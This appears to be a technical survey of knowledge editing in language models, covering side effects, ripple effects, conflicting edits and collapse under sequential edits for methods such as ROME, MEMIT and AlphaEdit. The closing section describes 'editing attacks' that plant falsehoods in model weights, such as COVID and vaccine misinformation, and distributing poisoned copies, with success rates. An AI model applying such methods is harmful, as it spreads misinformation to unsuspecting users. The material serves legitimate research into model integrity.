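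A null-space constraint protects chosen keys by keeping the update's row vector at a right angle to them. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method by Fang and colleagues, uses this constraint, which *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (K S and Hariharan, 2026) describes as a theoretical guarantee that edits leave preserved knowledge undisturbed. The guarantee covers only the keys chosen for preservation. To protect (0.6,0.8) in the example, the row vector has to change from (1,0) to (1,−0.75). The layer still returns (0,2) for the subject, and the edit no longer changes the output for (0.6,0.8). But the output for (0,1), which the original edit didn't affect, moves to (0.75,−0.5). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which gives more room to avoid such changes, but it also has far more keys to protect.

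### Other facts about the same subject

Keys overlap most when they come from the same subject. Because GPT-style models process text from left to right, "Germany" has the same key in "Last year Germany's capital was" and "Last year Germany's population was". The edited layer returns nearly the same new value in both prompts, so the model retains the population only if that value still encodes it. ROME's search for v* guards against such losses with a single prompt, "Germany is a", which covers very little of what a model can store about a country.

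Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured the loss of other facts after an edit. They trained small models from scratch on invented facts, so they knew everything the models had learned. The facts linked 200 entities through 50 relations. In one set, every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked, and in the other a few entities had most of the links, as in real-world knowledge. The models had 6, 12 or 24 layers and answered about 99% of questions correctly before editing. After a ROME edit, they still got right at least 99% of the facts that shared the edited relation but had a different subject, but only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the edited subject.

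Takahashi and colleagues attribute this difference to the update matrix, which shifted the layer's output more for the subject's own facts than for facts about other subjects. In one 6-layer model, the average shifts were 19.2 and 3.8. But the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation. In the 24-layer model that lost the most, the averages were much closer, at 5.9 and 4.7, yet only 17% of the subject's own facts survived, compared with more than 99% of facts about other subjects.

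Among facts about the edited subject, those whose relation had a vector similar to the edited relation's were more likely to change. Editing a subject with more facts also did more total damage. In the models trained on unevenly linked facts, the rank correlation between the number of facts and the damage was 0.82 to 0.94. Some of this correlation is expected if an edit mostly harms facts about its own subject, because a subject with more facts has more that can be damaged.

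Edits can also damage real facts about the same subject. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the RippleEdits benchmark from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The benchmark contains edits to 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had known before the edit. Some questions test whether the model still knows other facts about the subject. For example, giving the musician Prince a new sibling should not change who his mother is. GPT-2 XL answered 37.6% of these questions correctly after ROME edits, 39.1% after MEMIT and 34.4% after MEND.

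In the same model, ROME scores about 76% on the CounterFact locality test by Meng and colleagues, which covers only other subjects and so doesn't detect this loss.

### The new object in the wrong place

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in the 355-million-parameter GPT-2-medium. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The mention also raised the model's scores for related words such as "Vatican". The researchers call this the problem of "loud facts".

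One test of whether an edit disturbs other facts puts the edited statement in front of CounterFact's locality prompts. After an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes if it gives French a higher probability than English. The pass rates were as follows.

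| Model and method | Ordinary prompt | Edited statement in front |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82 | 40 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79 | 33 |

The extra sentence contains the wrong answer, so it lowers the scores of unedited models too. The fair comparison is therefore within the last column, where ROME lowers GPT-2 XL's score by 38 percentage points and GPT-J's by 30. The sentence also names both the subject and the new object, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the subject's name. A sentence that names only the subject, such as "Danielle Darrieux made many films", would be a cleaner test.

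Attention is a more likely explanation than overlap between the keys for Montesquieu and Darrieux. The name Darrieux produces its own key, the edited layer adds the new value to that token's vector, and attention can carry information from that vector to later tokens, even when the question is about somebody else. Key overlap can't explain the result, since the models mostly get Montesquieu right when the sentence is absent.

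The new object intrudes so easily because edits tend to overfit, making it excessively probable. On the longer prompts, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the correct object a probability 8 percentage points higher than the wrong one, on average. After ROME edits, the wrong object was 38 points ahead, even though the questions were about unedited subjects. ROME's search for v* encourages this because no term in its objective rewards stopping before the new object's probability gets close to 1.

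Overfitting also causes wrong answers to questions that depend on the new fact. Takahashi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that edited models give the target object too high a probability when asked complex questions. For example, if an edit changes the capital of Germany to Paris, an overfitted model asked which river flows through the German capital might answer "Paris" instead of "the Seine".

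### Consequences that the edit does not reach

One example edit in the RippleEdits paper makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, so other answers have to change as well. Carminowe's siblings must now include Prince (logical generalization). The professions of Prince's siblings must include Carminowe's, which tests whether the model can combine the edit with a fact about Carminowe. The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records must include Carminowe, which tests whether the model can combine the edit with the fact that Prince founded the label. Cohen and colleagues call such changes ripple effects, though other researchers use the same term for unwanted changes. GPT-2 XL gave the following percentages of correct answers, averaged over the recent, random and popular facts.

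| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Combining with facts about the new object | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Combining with facts that lead to the subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

Edits carried over when the question used another name for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson for Prince, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting. They carried over to logical consequences much less often when the subject was well known. In GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Larger models did better overall across sizes from 345 million to 20 billion parameters.

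The formula for Δk′ suggests why a rank-one edit fails here. The prompt "The sibling of Nicholas Carminowe is" produces Carminowe's key, but ROME builds its update to change the outputs for other keys as little as possible. More overlap with the edited key wouldn't help, because Carminowe's entry should hold the value for "Prince", and leakage would add some of the value for "Nicholas Carminowe" instead.

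In most of the failures, the model no longer gives the old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failed answers for each of several models. After ROME edits, LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, gave the old answer in 20.5% of the failures, declined to answer in 45%, with text like "unknown", and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. GPT-2 XL gave wrong or unrelated answers more often, in 42% of its failures. An edit can therefore fail to update a fact that follows from it and still damage what the model knew about that fact.

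In-context editing worked better than any of the writes. Cohen and colleagues began each question with "Imagine that", followed by the edited fact. On average, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points in LLaMA and by more than 10 in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. Even with this method, GPT-3, then a large commercial model, answered only 31% to 69% of the logical-generalization questions correctly, depending on the subset, and often declined to answer. These models are old, but *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to carry an edit to its consequences, still describes logical generalization as the most challenging kind of ripple effect.

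### Edits that contradict each other

Two edits can each succeed and still leave the model with incompatible facts. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first changed Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, then changed Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The second edit should displace the first, so the model should no longer pair Jacques with Marie. They tested whether the newer pairing was now more probable than the older one. On their "implicit" version of this test, ROME scored 0% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The older fact's probability barely changed, rising by 0.65% in one model and falling by 0.06% in the other.

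When both edits concerned the same subject and relation, ROME replaced the first answer with the second more than 99% of the time. The difference arises because ROME stores the first fact under Marie's key and the second under Jacques's, so the second write does not target what the layer returns for Marie. Fine-tuning and MEND, which don't store a fact under its subject's key, were much better at lowering the older fact's probability, but they still scored only 4% to 15% on the implicit test.

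Two edits can also contradict each other through a third fact. Li and colleagues changed the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, then changed Shakespeare's writing language from French to German. The fact that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* connects the two edits, and neither should alter it. In GPT-J, the second ROME edit cut the probability of such connecting facts by 81%. In this example, the connecting fact and the second edit are both about Shakespeare, so this is probably another case of an edit weakening other facts about its subject.

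Software can check for the conflict before an edit because it follows from simple logical rules. *OneEdit* (2024) keeps a knowledge graph, a structured list of facts, alongside the model. It checks whether the graph already has an object for the new fact's subject and relation, and whether the new fact clashes with the reversed relation.

Li and colleagues found a subtler harm, which they call knowledge distortion. They chose questions with several correct answers, such as which awards the journalist Uri Avnery received, then changed one correct answer to a wrong one and used a second edit to change it back. After both edits with ROME, 67% to 79% of the other correct answers were less probable than in the original model. With fine-tuning in GPT-J, the figure was 96% to 97%.

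This measure counts any decrease, however small, and random changes would lower about half of the probabilities. MEMIT's 50% and 53% in GPT-2 XL are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, while the ROME and fine-tuning figures are well above half. Overfitting is a likely cause, because the second edit makes the restored answer so probable that less probability is left for the others. Li and colleagues' remedy supports this explanation, since only 2% to 5% of the others became less probable when they used MEMIT to write three correct answers together. In GPT-J, though, the success rate on the harder half of their data fell from 99.7% to 80.3%.

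### Two accounts of wider damage

These failures all involve facts with some connection to the edit. Edited models can also get worse at general reasoning, and there are two proposed explanations for how a local write could cause this.

The first hypothesis, representation shattering, is based on the geometry of a model's internal vectors (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024, *Representation Shattering in Transformers*). The vectors for related things often form a shape. In Llama-3.1-405B, for example, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a ring when projected onto a plane. The model can use this shape to work out answers it never saw in training. According to the hypothesis, an edit that moves one fact distorts the whole shape, and the distortion is greater when the new object lies further from the old one.

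Nishi and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer trained on 2,048 invented entities. They arranged the same entities in three different circular orders and taught the model which entities lay up to four steps away in either direction. They then used ROME to replace a correct neighbour with a wrong one. The next table gives the average effect on an order that the edit was not meant to change.

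| Distance between old and new object | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 steps | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 steps | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 steps | −75.4 | 27.3 |

The distortion measure compares the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖,

where D is the table of distances and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Falsehood wasn't needed for damage. Edits that corrected the model's own mistakes lowered its recall by about 22 points on average, and across these edits R accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss (r² = 0.905).

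If R is a plain ratio, as the formula implies, a value of 20 means distances changed by about twenty times their original size. A distance can't shrink by more than its original size, so the entities must have moved far apart. The experiment could then have partly measured the effects of oversized updates, which cause whole-model collapse.

Nishi and colleagues used the months of the year to test a real model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The correct completion of "January is followed eight months later by the month of" is September. They used MEMIT to make the model answer such prompts one, two or three months too early, with 36 edits in each case. As the error grew, the ring-shaped representation of the months became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge and reasoning, gradually fell. Each edited model had received 36 edits, so the result doesn't show that one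 edit would do this.

Nishi and colleagues see this pattern as compelling evidence of a causal link, though they don't claim formal proof. Ordinary leakage is a simpler explanation that also fits. Moving a fact further usually makes the gap v* − Wk larger, which increases the shift for every overlapping key, so leakage would also do more harm at longer distances. The distorted ring could be a symptom of this leakage.

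Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) propose the second explanation in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (ICML). It is called the "dimensional Collapse Hypothesis" or the "Representation Space Collapse Hypothesis", depending on the version of the abstract. They hypothesize that a model's internal space contains fragile directions, and that a local edit can spread along them until it interferes with the whole model and reasoning collapses. On this account, the harm depends on the update's direction, regardless of what the edited fact is about.

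Ren and colleagues compared editing methods while varying the complexity of the knowledge and the number of edits. The methods consistently damaged the models' core abilities. A simple method that retrieves the new fact without changing the weights did better in every condition. This is recent evidence that the harm isn't confined to models from 2019 to 2023. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because any theory in which writes cause damage predicts that a method without writes will do better.

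*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) suggests that the fragile directions may be the dominant singular directions of the original weights, those with the largest singular values. However, its evidence comes from long series of edits rather than single edits.

The two accounts make different predictions about updates scaled to the same norm. Shattering predicts more damage when the new object is further from the old one, with the worst damage to things that belong to the same shape, such as the other months. The collapse hypothesis predicts more damage when the update lies along a fragile direction, even if it moves December only to November. A random rank-one update that encodes no fact should then do just as much damage if it lies along the same direction.

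Another test would be to remove the part of an edit that lies along the fragile directions. If reasoning recovered while the ring of months stayed distorted, shattering could not have caused the loss of reasoning. Both accounts could still be partly right, because the directions that determine the ring's shape may also be fragile.

### What else should change when one fact changes?

Calling a change a side effect assumes that it should not have happened. Let p be the probability that the model gives to some other fact before the edit, p′ the probability it gives afterwards, and q the probability it should give afterwards. The error is the distance between p′ and q, so calculating it requires choosing q first. Locality tests set q equal to p, meaning the probability should not change. Ripple tests set q close to 1 for any fact that follows from the edit by some rule.

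Tests of an edit's side effects can contradict each other. Cohen and colleagues point out that when the footballer Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too. If editing his team in the model also updates his country of residence, that counts as a success in a ripple test but as damage in a test of whether his other facts stayed the same.

To separate the two kinds of fact, the paper uses a hand-compiled list of which relations depend on which, covering 54 relations. It gives the identity of Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should not change when Prince gains a sibling. But under its rule for siblings, siblings have the same mother, so making Carminowe a sibling of Prince should change the mother of one of them.

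The conflict tests depend on similar assumptions. Li and colleagues edit a model so that it gives French as the language of *Hamlet*, then edit it again so that it gives German as the language Shakespeare wrote in. They expect the model to then answer that *Hamlet* is in German, but a reader could just as reasonably keep the first edit and conclude that Shakespeare wrote one play in French.

Belief revision is the general philosophical problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that model editing inherits this problem, for which no single accepted theory exists. One classical approach treats each belief as either held or not held, and keeps beliefs consistent by giving up those with the least explanatory power. Bayesian theories, which the paper uses as its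 standard, allow degrees of belief.

One of their examples is an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. The edit doesn't specify whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so it's unclear what probability the model should assign to Obama being American. An edit that moves the British prime minister out of 10 Downing Street without giving a new address raises the same difficulty. It's also hard to begin listing what else would be different if the moon were made of cheese.

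It can also be hard to determine how much an edit should change a model's confidence in related claims. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, its estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous should change, but few people could say by how much, and experts might disagree. The right answer also depends on what the model already believed, and Hase and colleagues know of no earlier evaluation of editing that took a model's background beliefs into account.

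The usual benchmarks make it harder to tell which other facts an edit should change. Hase and colleagues note that almost all of them turn true statements into false ones. A researcher can look up most of the consequences of a real change, such as a new prime minister. But if an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, someone has to decide whether the *Mona Lisa* is now in Rome as well.

A language model may also lack a single set of beliefs to revise. It learned from many authors, and some researchers see it as a simulator of different speakers. An edit might then change what the model writes as one speaker but not as the others. On another view, a model is more like a database, and the people who maintain it are responsible for keeping its entries consistent. When an edit fails to carry over to related facts, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to be consistent, or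 its tendency to reproduce what different authors wrote.

The Messi and *Hamlet* cases depend on these questions, so a percentage from such a test partly measures how closely the model's answers follow the rules its designers chose. Some other findings don't depend on them. No theory of belief revision implies that Obama was born in Rome because the Louvre is there, or that correcting one mistake should erase a fifth of a model's knowledge.

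Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which the correct probabilities after an edit can be calculated. They took entities and relations from Wikidata and added dependencies between facts, so that someone who studied at a school of architecture is likely, though not certain, to be an architect. They generated sentences from this world and trained a language model on them from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit, such as the probability that a person is an architect after an edit changes where they studied. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these values. Edits therefore carry over poorly to related facts even when the correct answer is known, at least in a model far simpler than those people use.

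## Damage that builds up over many writes

Anyone who maintains a model by editing it has to make many edits, each on top of the last. After T edits to one layer, its matrix is

W_T = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T,

and the output for an unrelated key k′ has moved by the sum of all the shifts Δₜk′. A single shift may be too small to change any answer. If the shifts point in unrelated directions, their sum grows roughly with the square root of T, and if they point the same way, it grows in proportion to T. Nothing in the ROME formula makes later updates cancel earlier ones, so the layer tends to drift away from its original weights.

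Later edits also start from a model that earlier edits have changed. In the two-dimensional example, the first edit left a matrix with rows (0,0) and (2,1), which returns (0,2) for the key (1,0). Suppose a second edit should make the layer return (1,0) for the key (0.6,0.8). The original layer returned (0.6,0.8) for this key, a gap of (0.4,−0.8). The edited layer returns (0,2), so the gap is now (1,−2), and the second update has to be 2.5 times as large. With C still the identity, the new matrix has rows (0.6,0.8) and (0.8,−0.6). It returns (1,0) for the new key, but it also returns (0.6,0.8) for (1,0), so the first edit is lost. In MEMIT, which writes to several layers, a change in a lower layer also alters the keys that the higher layers receive. These may no longer match the keys under which earlier edits stored their facts.

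The fragile directions that Ren and colleagues describe are those in which a model's internal signal is weakest, so even small accumulated shifts can matter there. In layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value of the internal vectors is about four million times the smallest. A shift that is negligible in the strongest direction can exceed the signal in the weakest, and this relative distortion grows with the number of edits if they push the same way. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a large distortion does not by itself mean that the model fails. Across a sequence of MEMIT edits, edits were less reliable when distortion was greater (a rank correlation of −0.96), but both change as edits accumulate, so the correlation is weak evidence that distortion makes edits less reliable.

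### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, followed this process edit by edit. They drew four random sets of 1,000 facts from CounterFact, with no subject repeated within a set, and wrote each set into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. As they did so, they measured whether new edits worked, whether the model remembered earlier ones, and how well it did on four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive.

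With ROME, the damage came in two phases. During gradual forgetting, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and neighbouring facts and got worse at the tasks. Then a single edit caused catastrophic forgetting, in which the model lost almost all the earlier edits, could no longer do the tasks and became hard to edit at all. This happened after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the run. The edited layer's weights moved slowly away from their original values in the first phase, then changed sharply at the start of the second. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the layer eventually changes so much that later layers can't use its output.

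Constrained fine-tuning caused rapid forgetting of earlier edits but no sudden break, while MEND lost earlier edits almost immediately.

ROME's sudden phase is mostly the mismatched-key error again, since the edits that triggered it also disabled a fresh model. With MEMIT, accumulated edits can make an otherwise harmless edit destructive. In a run of 2,000 single edits to GPT-J, catastrophic forgetting began after about 1,400, but the edit that set it off did no such harm when it was made first. The figure of 1,400 comes from one sequence in one model, so it is not a general limit.

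Gradual damage can also be serious before a model collapses. GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before its sudden collapse, although MEMIT left GPT-J's task scores largely intact.

The number of edits a model can take varies widely with the method. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that most methods preserved Llama2-7B's abilities for fewer than 20 edits, but PMET preserved them for hundreds. After 10,000 sequential edits, ROME, MEMIT and PMET had all completely disrupted the models' knowledge.

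### Hard facts and ordinary facts

The Butterfly Effect paper tested how much the choice of facts matters. Yang and colleagues collected the 107 CounterFact facts that had collapsed at least one of their three models in a single ROME edit, and picked another 107 at random from the rest. They then edited the facts in each set into the models one after another, using four methods. With the first set, the model collapsed in ten of the 12 combinations of method and model, each time in fewer than 60 edits.

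One of the two exceptions was MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, which ended with a perplexity of 72.9, close to the original 68.4. But only 23 of its 107 edits worked, and it avoided collapse mostly because so many failed. On a larger set of 469 hard facts, it again avoided collapse, but only about 1.3% of the edits worked. The other exception was constrained fine-tuning on GPT-J, where perplexity rose from 50 to 269 after the 107 edits and to 2,109 after the larger set.

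The following results are for Llama2-7b after 107 edits. LAMBADA is the last-word test described earlier, and Natural Questions tests factual knowledge. Both scores come from the runs on ordinary facts.

| Method | Perplexity, ordinary facts | LAMBADA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | Perplexity, hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37.3 | 68.1 | 18.6 | 37.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2,120 |
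| MEND | 44,600 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40,700 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 49.2 | 1.2 | 68,500 |
| ROME | 37.5 | 67.3 | 17.3 | 119 billion |

ROME left the model almost unchanged on ordinary facts, while MEND and constrained fine-tuning ruined it on both sets. With MEMIT, the model lost nearly all its ability to answer factual questions, so Yang and colleagues are too generous when they conclude that both ROME and MEMIT preserve the model's capabilities on ordinary facts.

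ROME's collapse on the hard facts is no surprise, because its own failures defined the set. These runs also used the original code.

### Long sequences with the corrected formula

In the paper that introduced r-ROME, Gupta and colleagues wrote 5,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J in sequence. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns.

| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Overall |
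|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |

Each CounterFact test only checks which of two objects the model rates as more probable, so guessing would score about 50%. The original code's results are not far above that. With r-ROME, most edits survived, but locality, the score on neighbouring facts, was poor. It was 80.6% when the same 5,000 edits were made separately, and about two-thirds of that advantage over guessing disappeared when they accumulated. The updates also kept growing, though smoothly, and according to the paper, performance on other tasks still declines at scale.

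Editing did much worse in tests with realistic questions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions from three standard question-answering datasets. They let each edited model write its answer freely and had another language model judge it. When they applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model, r-ROME corrected between 56% and 69% of the errors in Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. After 1,000 edits in sequence with r-ROME, each model got 0.1% of the edited questions right. With MEMIT, the models got between 0% and 0.2% right.

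The stricter scoring can't explain most of this collapse. Under the usual scoring, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer, r-ROME reached only 3% to 11% after 1,000 edits. The models and the facts also differ from those in the r-ROME paper, and nobody has separated the two effects. Either way, r-ROME's success on GPT-J does not carry over to every model and dataset.

A variant of fine-tuning kept between 23% and 53% of its corrections, but afterwards the models answered at most 20% of unrelated questions correctly. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, did not change the answers to unrelated questions, but models edited with it answered at most 2.2% of the edited questions correctly.

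Yang and colleagues also found that later edits erased earlier ones. They used MEMIT to write 100 facts into Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well initially, but its success rate fell sharply as they added more batches, and the later batches were less successful from the start. Writing 1,000 facts in one batch worked better than writing them in many small ones, though the success rate stayed below 30%. A maintainer could therefore save up corrections and write them together, but known errors would stay in place for longer.

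### Keeping updates away from protected knowledge

The main response to these results is to restrict each update so that it cannot change the layer's output for knowledge worth keeping. MEMIT can reduce accuracy on old facts somewhat in order to fit a new one. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes this trade-off by allowing only updates that leave the layer's output unchanged for a chosen set of keys.

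Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to protect. AlphaEdit splits the matrix K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another, and their eigenvalues, which measure how heavily the protected keys use each direction. It collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero in a matrix Û and forms the projection

P = ÛÛᵀ.

For any such eigenvector u, ‖K₀ᵀu‖² = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = 0, so u is at a right angle to every protected key. Therefore, PK₀ = 0. The paper calls these unused directions the null space.

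The update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where K₁ holds the new keys and R the gaps between wanted and current values, as in MEMIT. K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, and I is the identity matrix. To check the protection, multiply both sides on the right by the expression in brackets and then by K₀. Every term that contains PK₀ vanishes, which leaves ΔK₀ = 0. Therefore

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀,

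and the layer returns exactly what it did before for every protected key, however large the update is. The same holds for any weighted sum of protected keys, so a sample can protect facts it does not contain.

The proof depends on how well K₀ represents the knowledge that should survive. AlphaEdit estimates K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. It assumes that everything worth keeping, including reasoning, coding and refusing dangerous requests, uses only directions that these facts also use. The proof doesn't cover a key with a component outside those directions.

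The protection is also approximate. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so Fang and colleagues treat those up to 0.01 as zero. The protected keys can therefore have small components in the directions open to edits, and these can matter once the accumulated update is large.

Earlier edits get weaker protection because the formula penalises changes to what the layer returns for K_p but does not forbid them. Edits are also limited to the directions that the protected keys leave free, and each key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries. Once there are more edits than free directions, the layer generally can't return a freely chosen value for each edit.

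Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On Llama 3 8B, its efficacy was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Two other methods that restrict updates, PRUNE and RECT, reached 68.3% and 66.1%. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT was small because MEMIT reached 98.6%. Llama 3 kept its scores on six general language tests through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while its scores approached zero after 2,000 edits with the other methods.

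### Independent tests of AlphaEdit

In their *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), Suresh and Hariharan repeated the 2,000-edit experiment with the released code and added five newer models. They measured efficacy, the percentage of edits that worked, after all 2,000 edits.

| Model | Efficacy | Locality before | Locality after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 83.4 | 75.7 |
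| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.7 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.3 | 86.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 48.9 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

Results on the original three models closely matched the published figures, and the method also worked on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. But locality fell in every model, by about 20 percentage points in Llama 3 8B. This is consistent with the proof, because the keys for the neighbouring facts may lie partly outside the protected directions, or attention may carry the new values to those facts from other words in the prompt.

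AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2 and Phi-3. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about editing, because the unedited model already scored near chance, which suggests a fault in the set-up. For Gemma 2, Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalization step after the feed-forward block, which rescales the block's output before the model adds it to the token's vector. That could make AlphaEdit miscalculate the values it writes. The protection would still work, because if an edit leaves a layer's output for a protected key unchanged, the rescaled output is unchanged too.

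They then continued to 10,000 edits with four of the models. At 5,000, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four, no better than guessing. At 10,000, it was still near 48% in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B but had risen to 69% in Llama 3 8B and 98% in GPT-J. They leave open whether GPT-J really recovered. Nothing in AlphaEdit's formula restores lost facts, so a measurement error at 5,000 edits seems more likely. The exact point of failure on CounterFact is therefore uncertain.

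The evidence that Llama 3 8B declined is firmer because its scores fell on other tests too. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its score fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones that sound similar. The model's score on it was stable until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply. Thousands of factual edits can therefore weaken a model's safety behaviour even if none of them concerns safety.

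Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even after 2,000 edits, when the usual scores were excellent. They replaced a faulty text-generation function, which improved the unedited models' output but not the edited models'. They couldn't determine whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or from the edits.

Ren and colleagues judged AlphaEdit by freely written answers. After they wrote their whole zsRE set into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model gave the new answer to 69.5% of the edited questions and 55.5% of paraphrases. It scored only 8.4% on locality and 8.6% on portability, but these low scores are not all due to editing, because both tests are hard even for an unedited model. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, locality was 15.5% before editing and 8.0% after a sequence of AlphaEdit edits. Portability rose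 from 4.4% to 7.6%, so the model could use the new facts in further questions only slightly more often than before.

The protection worked better for reasoning. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit left the DeepSeek model's accuracy on mathematics and other reasoning tests close to the original, while ROME reduced it almost to zero. But in the sequential test, AlphaEdit produced the new answer for only 46% of the edited questions, compared with 90% for SCR, the retrieval method mentioned earlier. SCR also left locality at 15.5%. However, SCR is slower because each answer requires a retrieval step and a longer prompt.

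## Planting falsehoods, bias and hidden triggers

An edit works the same way whether the new fact is true or false. To make a model say that vaccines contain microchips, an attacker replaces the object in the triple (vaccines, contain, antigens), just as a maintainer would to correct a mistake. The ROME formula depends on the new object only through the value v*, and the search for v* is the same for any object. Because the CounterFact dataset consists of false statements, ROME's efficacy on it is also its success rate at planting falsehoods.

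An attacker needs the model's weights and a way to get other people to use the altered copy. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but changing a closed commercial model would take an insider or a break-in. Someone who can only chat with a hosted model cannot edit it. To reach users, the attacker could upload the altered copy to a public repository, as in the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, or replace the copy that an organisation already runs. The attack does not require the model's training data or expensive hardware.

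### Common-sense and specialist falsehoods

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, call such a write an "editing attack". They tested it on Llama3-8b, Alpaca-7b, Vicuna-7b and two versions of Mistral-7b, all chat models from 2023 or 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. ChatGPT generated false claims, and people and stronger models picked out the misleading ones. The tests used 100 common-sense falsehoods, such as "Boiled garlic water cures COVID-19", and 100 specialist ones with rare technical terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination".

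They compared ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and in-context editing. The first two change the weights. In-context editing does not, so an attacker who uses it has to control the prompt. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the false object. With ROME, Llama3-8b's answers matched in the following percentages of cases.

| Test | Common sense, before | Common sense, after | Specialist, before | Specialist, after |
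|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1 | 90 | 2 | 52 |
| Generalization | 10 | 70 | 0 | 47 |
| Portability | 2 | 72 | 2 | 29 |

Results varied widely between models. The next table gives the efficacy after each kind of edit, with common-sense falsehoods first and specialist ones second.

| Model | ROME | Fine-tuning | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 90 / 52 | 88 / 67 | 76 / 60 |
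| Mistral-7b v0.1 | 85 / 83 | 29 / 42 | 99 / 100 |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 73 / 58 | 35 / 16 | 95 / 88 |
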